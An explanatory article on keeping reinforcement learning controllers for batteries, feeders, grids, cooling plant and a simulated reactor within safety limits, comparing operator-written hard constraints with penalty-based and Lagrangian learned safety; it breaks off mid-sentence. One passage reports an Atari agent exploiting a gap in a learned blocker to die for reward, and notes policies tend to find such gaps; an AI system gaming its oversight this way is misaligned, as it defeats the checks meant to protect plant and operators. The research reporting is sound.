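# Operator-written hard constraints for reinforcement learning controllers in energy systems, compared with learned safety

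## Learning controllers in energy systems and the people who supervise them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that maximizes a numerical score. Researchers have used it to decide when batteries charge, steady the voltage on local power lines, relieve overloaded lines in simulated transmission grids and run the cooling plant of large buildings. All of this equipment has operating limits, and a program that learns by trial and error will eventually violate one.

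Engineers have two broad ways of preventing that, and many systems combine them. The people responsible for the plant can write down what the controller must never do, and separate software can then block any command that breaks a rule. Or the designers can penalize violations during training and rely on the controller to learn to avoid them.

Much of the research has stayed in simulation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, let a learning controller run the chillers at a university and at a mixed commercial building. It used about 9% less energy than Trane's conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

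### One battery controller

*Enhancing Microgrid Reliability with Human-in-the-Loop Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Hollweg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller small enough to follow by hand. It runs a simulated 100 kWh battery attached to a community microgrid, a small power system that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own ("islanded"). Each hour the controller takes one of three *actions*: charge, discharge or stay idle.

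The controller chooses an action based on the *state*, the information it has about the situation. For a battery, the main part of the state is the state of charge, the energy stored as a percentage of capacity. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of simulated control problems, adds the battery's temperature, estimates of demand and generation, buying and selling prices, and the time of day and year. The *policy* is the function that turns a state into an action.

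After each action the controller receives a *reward*. Bui and colleagues define it as the income from energy sold, minus the cost of energy bought, minus a penalty if the microgrid has to cut off some of its customers' demand. A controller that maximized only the next reward would never charge, because buying energy costs money now and the income arrives hours later. The controller therefore uses an *action value*, or Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

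In this design the Q-values sit in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step the program revises one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ discounts the future and $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the entry. Take some invented figures. The entry for discharging stands at 4, the sale brings in 6, the best entry in the next state is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new estimate is 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5. That is 6.5 above the old entry, which rises by a tenth of the gap, to 4.65. (The cooling controller has 50 measurements and 12 commands to deal with, far too many combinations for a table, so Luo and colleagues estimate Q-values with neural networks.)

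A new table gives no guidance, so the program also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best to learn what they do. Bui and colleagues have it act at random with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. They lower ε from 1 to 0 during training, so the earliest decisions are entirely random.

### Why exploration is dangerous on real plant

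A controller that chooses among three actions with equal probability orders a discharge a third of the time, even when the battery is already at its lower charge limit. This is harmless in simulation. Lee, Avery and Young (2023) point out in *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for energy companies, that on real plant the poor actions required for exploration can have unacceptable consequences, while restricting exploration can leave the controller with a worse policy. Learning on real plant is also slow. The cooling system recorded data every five minutes, or around 300 samples a day, and the facility manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

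How bad a violation is depends on the equipment. For a battery, a violation usually means a state of charge outside a chosen range. Bui and colleagues use 10% to 90%; *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management* (2025) uses 20% to 90%, for the battery's safety and longevity. In a microgrid, unmet demand can also be a violation. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark that includes a microgrid for an AI data centre, treats any unmet demand during an outage as a hard violation. These two limits can conflict during an outage, because when no other supply is left, keeping the battery above its minimum charge leaves demand unmet.

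On a distribution feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to customers, a violation means voltage outside the allowed band, typically within 5% of the nominal value (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026, *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*). *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) warns that unconstrained exploration in a power system can lead to voltage instability or cascading failures. In the transmission grid, overloaded lines disconnect automatically. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, describe how this can isolate generators and consumers and end in a blackout.

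Constraint violations are less serious in cooling systems. The water may be too warm for a while, and occupants may notice. Luo and colleagues write that the buildings could tolerate a small amount of violation, and the conventional controller sometimes broke the specified limits too.

### Hard constraints, learned safety and penalties

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every action the plant executes must meet, enforced by a mechanism the policy cannot change. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) gives a clear example. Its policy trains without any information about safety limits. However poor the policy is, a separate component simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its capacity.

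The guarantee holds only under its assumptions, though. If the simulation is wrong about the next step, a line can overload even with the check in force. A floor on a battery's charge depends on weaker assumptions, that the meter reads correctly and the battery follows commands.

A policy has *learned safety* when it avoids violations because of penalties, costs or corrections it received in training, and nothing outside it can block its actions. Akter and Nazaripouya trained several voltage controllers on a simulated feeder and tested them with all outside correction switched off. A controller trained with an automatically adjusted penalty left 0.41% of voltage readings outside the limits. Their full method, which also learned from corrected actions, left none outside the limits over 1,200 control steps. This is a good result, but it is still learned safety because nothing would have blocked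 a bad action.

A fixed penalty in the reward is neither of these, because the controller can still gain by breaking the limit. Suppose the designer subtracts $5 whenever the battery drops below its floor, and the extra energy sells for $6. The policy with the highest reward then breaks the floor, even though the training has worked as designed. A penalty can produce learned safety only if its size is right, which is hard to achieve. Too small a weight leaves persistent violations, as Akter and Nazaripouya explain, and too large a weight makes the controller overcautious. Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for their cooling limits. Some methods adjust the weight during training, using a Lagrange multiplier that rises while violations exceed a set budget, but this still only shapes the policy and does not block unsafe actions.

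*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard enforcement where a single violation would be catastrophic, and lists voltage limits in power systems among its examples. It accepts softer methods, such as penalties and Lagrange multipliers, for exploration in simulation, limits that express preferences, and violations from which the system can recover. Hard enforcement needs accurate models and tends towards caution. The review advises using both, with penalties during training and a hard filter when the controller runs. This seems sensible, as long as no one assumes that the penalties provide the filter's guarantee.

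### Limits on commands and limits on measurements

Whether software can prevent a violation depends on what the limit applies to. An *action constraint* limits the command itself. For example, if a chiller's setpoint (the temperature to which it should cool the water) has a permitted range, software can check the setpoint against that range before sending it. An *observation constraint* limits a later measurement, such as the water's actual temperature. That temperature depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the chiller, so software can only predict beforehand whether it will stay within the limit.

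The cooling controller had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. For each decision, it generated about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied all the action constraints. Neural networks then predicted the later measurements for each candidate, and the controller discarded any candidate whose prediction, plus a margin for the networks' disagreement, crossed a limit. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the best energy score.

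The action constraints therefore needed no forecast. The observation constraints held only if the predictions were correct, and in the live tests the controller satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. The observation constraints also only partly fit the definition of a hard constraint, because their fixed filtering rule relied on the same learned model that ranked the actions, and the team retrained that model every day.

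A 10% floor on a battery's state of charge is formally an observation constraint, because state of charge is a measurement. But it can be converted into a limit on the command, because the stored energy falls by the energy delivered divided by the battery's efficiency. A 100 kWh battery at 12% has 2 kWh above the floor, so at 95% efficiency it can deliver 1.9 kWh. At every step, *PowerZooJax* clips the battery command to what the current charge allows. A voltage limit on a feeder is harder to convert, because voltage also depends on what every customer on the line is doing.

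### Three jobs for people

People can write rules for a controller before it runs, correct it during training, or supervise it in live operation with the power to override it. Researchers call all three roles "human-in-the-loop", though they take different amounts of time and produce different things.

Bui and colleagues use the phrase mostly to mean writing rules. Two tables forbid discharging the battery at or below 10% charge, charging it at or above 90%, and charging or idling when an islanded microgrid is short of power. They also describe a person who monitors training and checks the Q-values, but the protection comes from the tables.

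In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a controller to set generator output in simulated grids. At intervals, a large language model scores the controller's behaviour against operating rules written in ordinary language, and that score becomes part of the reward. The human in the loop is an expert who inspects questionable scores and corrects them. After training, the policy runs without the language model or the expert.

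Akter and Nazaripouya also use the phrase for correction during training, but their "human" is an algorithm meant to imitate an operator. It previews each action's effect on the voltage and adjusts capacitor switches and battery power when it finds a violation. This may be a reasonable stand-in, but we can learn little from it about how a tired or hurried operator would do the job.

In the control-room design of Fuxjäger and colleagues, a program produces suggestions in under three seconds and ranks them for the grid operator on shift. The operator can test them in a simulation and confirms one before anything happens on the grid. Lee and colleagues likewise use "human in the loop" to mean a person who accepts or overrides recommendations.

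Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, take the broadest view. They find human involvement in development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and argue that all reinforcement learning is fundamentally human-in-the-loop. That is a fair description of how these systems get built, but the term then covers both choosing a reward function and pressing a confirm button, so a plant manager cannot use it to decide who needs to be in the control room overnight.

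A rule keeps working when the operator who wrote it is absent. A correction lasts only to the extent that the policy has learned it, and an override needs someone who is present, attentive and quick enough. In a grid, the time available ranges from several hours down to a few minutes after an equipment failure, according to Fuxjäger and colleagues. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) includes this problem in a competition for grid controllers by modelling the operator's attention as a budget that every alarm draws on.

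Written rules also stay in force when they are wrong. Luo and colleagues ran into combinations of action constraints that left the controller with no permitted action. They also found that facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but had great difficulty listing every constraint in advance. If an operator with an override is present, they can use that judgement on a case nobody foresaw.

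### Where a limit comes from and how the controller keeps it

A limit can come from a person, a standard, an equipment rating, or data. Whatever its source, designers can have software block actions that would violate it, or train the policy to respect it.

| Source of the limit | Blocked | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Luo and colleagues: the controller considers only commands within the limits agreed with facility managers | Tu and colleagues: operating rules in ordinary language change the reward during training |
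| A standard or rating | *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*: a check rejects actions that would overload a line | Akter and Nazaripouya: breaches of the usual 5% voltage band count as a cost in training |
| Data | *PowerZooJax*: software clips battery commands to a range it calculates from the current charge | *Gym4ReaL*: a cost for battery wear, calculated with a battery model, lowers the reward |

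The battery-wear example fits least well, because it penalizes wear without setting a limit. A limit can also come from more than one source. One temperature ceiling in the cooling project combined live measurements with values that the facility manager had chosen and might later change. Standards often supply only a starting point. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the fixed indoor temperatures that engineers conventionally take from the ASHRAE 55 comfort standard, 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, with targets that change with the outdoor temperature.

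The entry for Tu and colleagues is the most likely to mislead a plant owner. Their rules are about as close to an operator's own words as a controller can get, but Tu and colleagues say explicitly that they do not impose these rules as hard constraints. If the trained policy proposes an action that breaks a rule, the rule itself does not block the action.

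## Leaving the limits to be learned, with and without human corrections

When operating rules only shape the reward, as in Tu and colleagues' work, the policy learns whatever behaviour earned the highest score. How well it follows the rules then depends heavily on the penalty the designers set for a violation, and on whether training ever includes the action it should have taken instead.

### Choosing the weight of a penalty

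The simplest design subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the plant exceeds its limit. The designer computes the penalty by applying a penalty function and a fixed weight to the excess. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a new training algorithm, explains that the weight needed depends on the shape of the penalty. If the penalty grows smoothly from zero, for example with the square of the excess, the penalized problem typically matches the original constrained problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity.

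An invented example shows why. Suppose a battery can earn 6 dollars for every kWh it sells from below its charge floor. If it goes $x$ kWh below and the penalty is $\rho x^2$, the net gain is $6x - \rho x^2$, which is largest at $x = 3/\rho$. The best policy goes 1 kWh below the floor with a weight of $\rho = 3$, and 0.1 kWh below with a weight of 30. No finite weight brings this to zero, because the penalty for a small enough violation is always less than the gain. With a proportional penalty, $\rho x$, the best policy stops exactly at the floor once the weight exceeds 6.

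But to set the weight, the designer has to know the 6, which is the price of electricity. A weight of 7 works on an ordinary evening but fails during a price spike, which may well be when the operator most wants some energy left in the battery.

Setting the weight very high could make the battery overcautious, so that it stays well above its floor and sells very little. According to *CSPO*, large weights also increase the noise in the estimates that training uses to improve the policy.

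To measure how much the weight matters, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks, using 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 for each. The best weight varied greatly from task to task. Within a single task, tightening the limit sometimes reduced the reward very little and sometimes a great deal, so a weight that suited one limit was a poor basis for choosing the weight for another. They quote an earlier paper's remark that finding the right weight "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

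### From a price to a budget

Most operators would probably find it easier to name a tolerable amount of violation than a price for it. Researchers write this down as a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the textbook description of a reinforcement learning problem, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost, which might be 1 for every hour outside a limit and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$ for that cost. The problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

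$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost, usually with later steps weighted slightly less. If there are several limits, each has its own cost and budget. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, applied this formulation to voltage control because models of distribution networks are often incomplete or inaccurate, and a policy can learn the cost of its actions from experience without such a model.

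It is hard to search only among policies that meet the budget. Lagrangian methods therefore put the cost back into the score, so that training maximizes $J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)$, and then they adjust the weight $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[J_C(\pi) - d]\bigr)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and $\eta$ sets how quickly it moves.

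The earlier battery gained 6 dollars each time it broke its floor and paid a fixed penalty of 5. Now 5 is only the starting value of the multiplier, the budget is 1 hour below the floor in every 100, and $\eta$ is 0.5. In the first round the policy spends 4 hours in 100 below the floor, which is 3 over budget, so the multiplier rises by 1.5 to 6.5. Each violation now loses 50 cents, and the next policy stops violating. That puts it 1 hour under budget, so the multiplier falls to 6.0 and a violation would break even. If the policy still stays above the floor for one more round, the multiplier falls to 5.5, each violation gains 50 cents, and the cycle starts over.

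Training on real problems is less abrupt but has the same tendency. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe how the multiplier oscillates and overshoots, causing the policy to violate its constraints during training. They compare the standard update to integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated past error. They add a term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, which gives the update the same three terms as the PID controllers common in industry. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost, but tests the method only in simulation.

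In theory, the multiplier converges to the right value if the policy has time to settle between updates. Spoor and colleagues write that in practice, automatic updates don't guarantee that the cost limit will be met. They ran four navigation tasks, each with cost limits of 10 and 25, and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training. Three of the eight averages exceeded the limit under the standard update, four under the PID update, and four under fixed weights picked for each limit from the earlier sweep. Several of these excesses were slight, such as 25.5 against a limit of 25, but one task with a limit of 10 ended at 27.5 under the PID update. No update consistently did best.

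### What an average budget permits

Even a policy that meets its violation budget may not do what a plant owner expects. A budget of 1% of hours permits about 88 hours of violation a year, which could be scattered or fall in a single stretch of more than three and a half days. If the budget only counts hours, a voltage just outside its band counts the same as one that damages equipment. Weighting violations in proportion to their size solves this, but one severe excursion can then be masked by thousands of good hours.

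The cost is also averaged over many possible runs, so a policy that stays within the limit in 99 runs out of 100 and violates it throughout the other one meets the same 1% budget.

If a designer sets the budget to zero, the term in brackets in the update can never be negative, so the multiplier never decreases. Every violation raises it, including those from random exploration, so the designer again ends up with a weight that is too large.

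### A nuclear plant that follows demand

Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) deliberately used a one-way multiplier of this kind in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*. They simulated a 320 MW reactor cooled by molten salt. The reactor's output has to follow the grid's demand, and repeated temperature swings as the output changes can wear out components.

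The learning controller chooses a power setpoint rather than moving the reactor's control blades itself. Three conventional PID controllers then adjust the reactor and the pumps, holding the temperatures at the core steady. Nothing directly controls the temperatures on the secondary side, the salt circuit that carries heat away to the steam generator. Sun and colleagues set two limits there, a minimum temperature where the salt enters the heat exchanger and a maximum where it leaves. The reward falls with the squared gap between demand and the power setpoint, and each limit has a cost of 1 for every step in which the plant breaks it.

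They wanted the whole run to stay within both limits with high probability, which is stricter than an average budget. This is a *chance constraint*, and training cannot work with it directly. So they bounded the probability of at least one violation by the sum of the probabilities of a violation at each step. If that sum is at most $\delta$ for each of the two limits, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. For a 95% chance of a run with no violations, $\delta$ would have to be 0.025. A run has 2,250 steps, so each limit could be broken about once in 90,000 steps.

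Both multipliers start at zero and can only rise. The policy therefore learns to follow demand first and to stay within the temperature limits later, and it does not swing between safe and unsafe behaviour as the battery did above. However, a multiplier that rises too high cannot come back down.

One run on the detailed simulator takes days of computing, so the team trained on a simplified model fitted to its output. They trained on 21,600 runs and tested on 30 others. For comparison, they trained policies with fixed weights.

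| Weight on a violation | Share of time outside a limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned multipliers | 0.15% |

Violations fall by a factor of almost a hundred as the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and nobody could have known beforehand where in that range the drop would come. The multipliers reached a good value without a search. That is an advantage, although a designer who tried five weights would have come fairly close.

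The type of neural network also made a large difference. The 0.15% came from a policy that uses only the current state. Sun and colleagues also used the same learned multipliers to train a policy with a memory of recent states, and it spent 8.0% of the time outside a limit.

The result also falls well short of the chance constraint. A rate of 0.15% over 2,250 steps is about three violating steps per run. The probabilities then sum to more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, though some of the 30 test runs may well have had no violations. Sun and colleagues place their own method at the safety level where training only encourages a policy to satisfy its constraints.

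They then ran a policy on the detailed simulator. To keep the system stable, they had to add a small hard constraint, a limit on how far the policy's command could change from one step to the next. The policy followed demand well until a temperature came close to its limit. Then its commands began to oscillate, which made other parts of the plant unstable. The team suspects the simplified model, from which the policy had learned its caution near the limit. They had fitted that model only to smooth changes in demand, and it missed how sharply reactor power responds to sudden commands.

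### Correcting the action as well as charging for it

A cost penalizes a bad action without indicating a better one. For their voltage controller, Akter and Nazaripouya add corrections that supply the better action. A program that emulates an operator generates these corrections, so no person took part in the training.

The controller switches capacitor banks on and off and sets the power of batteries. Batteries can supply active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid and shifts its voltage. An *actor* network proposes a command for these devices, and *critic* networks estimate the command's action value. Software enforces the device ratings as hard limits on each command, but the controller has to learn to stay within the voltage limits.

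In training, a power-flow simulation first predicts the feeder voltages that each proposed command would produce. If every voltage stays between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the program starts to correct it.

The program first checks for a controllable capacitor bank at the point with the violation. If there is one, the program simulates it both on and off, and changes the command only if that improves the voltage.

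If this is not enough, the program adjusts a battery's reactive power. It simulates a slightly higher and a slightly lower setting to find how strongly the voltage responds. Suppose the predicted voltage is 0.94 and every 100 kvar of reactive power raises it by 0.005. The program then calculates a setting of 200 kvar to reach 0.95. If the battery can supply only 150, the program uses all 150 and makes up the rest with active power in the same way. If a violation remains, it tries other combinations across the feeder and keeps the one that reduces the violations most. It stops when the predicted violations are gone or after a maximum number of attempts, so a corrected command can still leave a voltage outside the band.

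The corrected command runs in place of the actor's own, and the policy learns from it in two ways. The actor's training penalises the squared distance between its command and the corrected one. The program also stores successful corrections in a separate memory and trains the actor on them from time to time, with a weight that fades so that the policy gradually relies less on the corrections.

The critics learn from both versions of the command. The program stores the rejected one with an artificially low reward, which is the lower of two numbers:

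$$r^{\text{rej}} = \min\{\, r^{\pi} - \kappa_H - \kappa_{\text{sev}}\, c,\;\; r^{H} - \Delta_r \,\}$$

Here $r^{\pi}$ is the reward of the rejected command, $r^{H}$ that of the corrected one and $c$ the size of the violation. The other symbols are constants that the designers choose. Suppose the rejected command would have earned −2.0, because it wasted little power, and the corrected one earned −2.3. If the penalties for the intervention and the violation total 0.2, the first number is −2.2, and the critics would still rate the unsafe command higher if the program stored that number. With a required gap $\Delta_r$ of 0.5, the second number is −2.3 − 0.5 = −2.8. The program stores −2.8 for the rejected command, so the corrected command is rated higher.

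A Lagrange multiplier also runs throughout, with a ceiling on its value. Once it reaches the ceiling, further violations cannot raise the price.

### How the trained voltage controllers compared

Akter and Nazaripouya switched off all corrections and tested five trained policies on the same load profiles, for 50 episodes of 24 intervals each, on a simulated 13-node feeder, a small standard test network. Their results table labels four of the policies only as baselines 1 to 4. Baselines 1 and 2 are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), both general-purpose learning algorithms. Baseline 3 is SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, and baseline 4 is a method that learns from rule-based corrections.

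The last of these comes from Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Volt/Var Control for Unbalanced Distribution Networks*. Their "human intervention module" is also a set of rules, which adjust the reactive power of solar installations during offline training. They tested it on a larger, 123-bus network, so its score here comes from a different feeder.

| Policy | Voltage readings outside the limits | Largest deviation from nominal (limit 0.05) |
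|---|---|---|
| PPO (baseline 1) | 2.82% | 0.0751 |
| SAC (baseline 2) | 0.487% | 0.0576 |
| SAC with a multiplier (baseline 3) | 0.406% | 0.0605 |
| Rule-based corrections (baseline 4) | 0.364% | 0.0565 |
| Multiplier and corrections together | 0% | 0.0489 |

These percentages are shares of voltage readings, taken at every phase of every node, not of time. They are consistent with 38 readings per interval, or 45,600 in all, so the policy with only a multiplier would then have had 185 bad readings. How these were spread would matter a good deal to an operator, because they could have fallen within 5 of the 1,200 intervals or affected as many as 185, which is 15% of the total.

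The multiplier did little on its own. Moving from PPO to SAC, with no multiplier or corrections in either, cut the bad readings from 1,288 to 222. Adding the multiplier to SAC cut them only to 185, and the worst deviation was larger than with plain SAC. Rule-based corrections without a multiplier brought them to 166. Only the combined method reached zero, and it also had the lowest power losses of the five. Akter and Nazaripouya credit the combination, saying the agent learns from the multiplier how much violations matter and from the corrections what to do about them. This is plausible, but their method also corrects more devices than baseline 4 does and stores rejected actions with its own rule, so the comparison cannot separate those effects. The table also gives one figure per method with no spread across repeated training, so the gap of 19 readings between the multiplier alone and the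 rule-based corrections alone could easily be luck.

There were no violations, but the margin was thin. The largest voltage deviation was 0.0489 against a limit of 0.05, a difference of about 0.13 volts on a 120-volt supply. A small error in the simulator's model of the feeder could exceed that margin, and 1,200 intervals without a violation give only a loose upper bound on the true violation rate.

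The training curves look even better than the test results, but they are weak evidence about the policy because the violation rate during training is measured on the commands the feeder received, including corrected ones. If a policy proposed a bad command in every interval and a program repaired each one, the recorded violation rate would be zero even though the policy had learned nothing. Akter and Nazaripouya make this point and tested with the corrections off for that reason. During training, the intervention rate is more informative because it falls only if the policy's own proposals improve.

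Corrections can also come from a language model. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that switches lines and substations in simulated transmission grids. The language model reviews the policy's stored experience, picks out poor decisions and proposes better ones, and a power-flow simulator checks each proposal before it is added to that experience. On grids of 36 and 118 buses, the policy earned more reward, kept the grid running longer and had lower safety costs than the methods it was compared with. As in the voltage studies, the corrections did not come from a grid operator.

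### Imitating a person who blocks actions

The best-known experiment with a real person in this role is in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). A person watched a learning program play three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every move that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over and checked every move from then on.

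The blocker is a shield that uses a learned rule. The policy cannot change it, so it has the form of a hard constraint, but its effectiveness depends on how well it recognizes bad actions. In Pong and Space Invaders it stopped every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the player can die in many ways, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker eventually failed. In that game, a player can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats an easy part of the level. The blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program learned to walk along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for its pursuer. This position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the blocker did not block it. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then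 spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths.

The blocker had seemed reliable for a long time before this happened. A policy in training explores at random and repeats whatever earns reward, so it will tend to find a gap in a learned blocker if exploiting it earns reward. In a battery controller, electricity prices could create that reward, and unusual weather or a changed network could expose the blocker to unfamiliar cases even without exploration.

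Accuracy is a poor measure of a blocker when catastrophes are rare. In the Pong experiment, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so a blocker that never blocked anything would have been right 99.4% of the time. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) emphasizes recall, the share of bad actions that the blocker catches. In the paper's tests on a simple navigation game, a blocker was about 20% more accurate on average when its examples came from a policy that plans with a model of its surroundings.

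In the same experiments, Saunders and colleagues trained other programs with a person blocking catastrophes at first, and then with only a penalty for causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, these programs never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than anything they could earn in a game and a few mistakes should have been enough for them to learn.

In Pong, the program kept attempting catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned. Once it rarely made the bad move, it had few recent examples of it, and further training slowly overwrote the earlier learning. The probability of the bad move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. With learning switched on, a program under the blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. When the team stopped the learning and had the program always pick its preferred move, the attempts stopped. A plant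 controller that keeps learning after installation could forget a limit in the same way, because after respecting it for a long time it would have few recent examples of breaking it.

A person's time sets another limit on this approach. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. A program that already avoided most catastrophes, with one in 100,000 observations, would have needed 110 days.

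Controllers in energy systems make decisions less often than a Pong agent, so waiting for examples of forbidden actions would be a bigger problem than labelling them. A battery controller that makes one decision an hour and proposes a forbidden action once in 166 decisions would take more than two years to produce 120 examples. In practice, the examples would have to come from a simulator. If an engineer can describe the forbidden action well enough to simulate it, they can often write it as a rule.

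### Why leave a limit to learning at all

Some limits are hard to write down. The facility managers who worked with Luo and colleagues could judge a situation when they saw it but struggled to list their constraints. Retzlaff and colleagues consider human input during learning particularly useful where the reward is hard or impossible to define. Saunders and colleagues never defined a catastrophe for the program, and instead counted whatever the person blocked as one. They also argue that hand-written checks do not scale to complex settings in which accidents take many forms. This argument is weak for a battery, which can go wrong in only a few ways, but much stronger for a building or a large grid.

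Zhang and colleagues turned their voltage and line limits into costs because hard limits heavily restrict a policy that is still exploring and indicate only whether an action was feasible. The policy can learn from a cost based on the share of lines over their limits that one overloaded line is better than ten. This information is useful in a simulator, where overloads do no harm, but it is a weaker reason to omit the hard limit once the controller runs on real equipment.

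The best reason to leave a limit to learning is that the controller can learn to avoid early mistakes that lead to a violation much later. Saunders and colleagues distinguish catastrophes that a last-moment intervention can prevent from those that follow from a much earlier mistake, and they tested their blocker only on the first kind. Breaching a battery's charge floor is of the first kind, because the controller can stop discharging when it reaches the floor. Unmet demand during a long outage is of the second kind, because once the battery is empty, no permitted command can make up for having sold the energy the evening before.

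A penalty for unmet demand can influence that earlier decision because action values include future rewards and penalties. A policy that has trained on enough outages can therefore learn to keep a reserve before one begins. The reactor policy showed modest foresight of this kind on the simplified model. About 2,100 seconds into one test, it stopped following the falling demand because the salt temperature would otherwise have crossed its limit.

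## Getting usable rules from plant operators

Software can block a forbidden command only if someone has written down exactly what is forbidden, and most plant operators have never had to do this. At the two sites where Luo and colleagues tested their cooling controller, a conventional program called the *sequence of operations* already decided which equipment to run and at what setpoints. Its instructions came from experience and basic physics. As long as they prevented problems, nobody needed a separate list of what the plant must not do. A learning controller needs that list because it tries commands that the old program never used.

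Luo and colleagues' account suggests a general procedure for making the list, though they do not set one out. Engineers and operators list the limits, sort them into action constraints and observation constraints, and state each one with its units, time horizon and exceptions. They then check whether all the rules can hold at once and test them on records of past operation. The cooling team found several of its mistakes only after the controller was running.

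### Listing the limits

Luo and colleagues developed their 83 constraints through many discussions with Trane and the facility managers, and from experience with Google's data-centre cooling system. The managers found it easier to judge situations than to list constraints, so it makes sense to ask them about situations. An engineer could pull fifty records from the past year, including the hottest afternoon and the day a chiller failed, and ask the manager whether each was acceptable. The engineer could then change one command in a record and ask again. The point at which the manager objects is a limit, possibly one nobody would have thought to mention. The team does not report doing this systematically.

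Some of the operators' answers cannot be written as a formula. Tu and colleagues distinguish rules about a measurable quantity, which operators often describe only loosely, from rules that are clear to an operator but hard to code because they depend on context or on several limits at once. Their language model scores the controller against both kinds. An expert reviews the scoring after severe or repeated violations, a run of low scores, or a score that does not match what happened on the simulated grid. The expert reads a summary of recent decisions, then either changes the score or rewrites the instructions for later scoring.

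On a 30-bus grid, these corrections cut the share of limits that the trained policy broke from 4.3% to 2.5%, and operating costs rose by about 10%. On a 118-bus grid, the share fell only from 9.3% to 8.3%, and costs rose by about 25%. Tu and colleagues used a single random seed, so the improvement on the 118-bus grid may well be luck, and a policy that breaks 8% of its limits is not ready for a real grid. But the way the expert works is sensible and would also suit rules written as formulas, because it is easier to correct a rule by looking at cases where it gave the wrong answer than by rereading it.

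### Stating each rule precisely

Luo and colleagues kept the rules for each site in a *facility configuration*, a description of the sensors, the available commands, the objective and the constraints. Each constraint was an inequality. A simple one might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F, or cap the highest reading of one temperature sensor over the coming interval at 45°F (about 7°C). Every observation constraint had to limit the reading of a single named sensor that the controller's commands could affect. The limit could be a fixed number or depend on other measurements.

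One of these limits was rather complicated:

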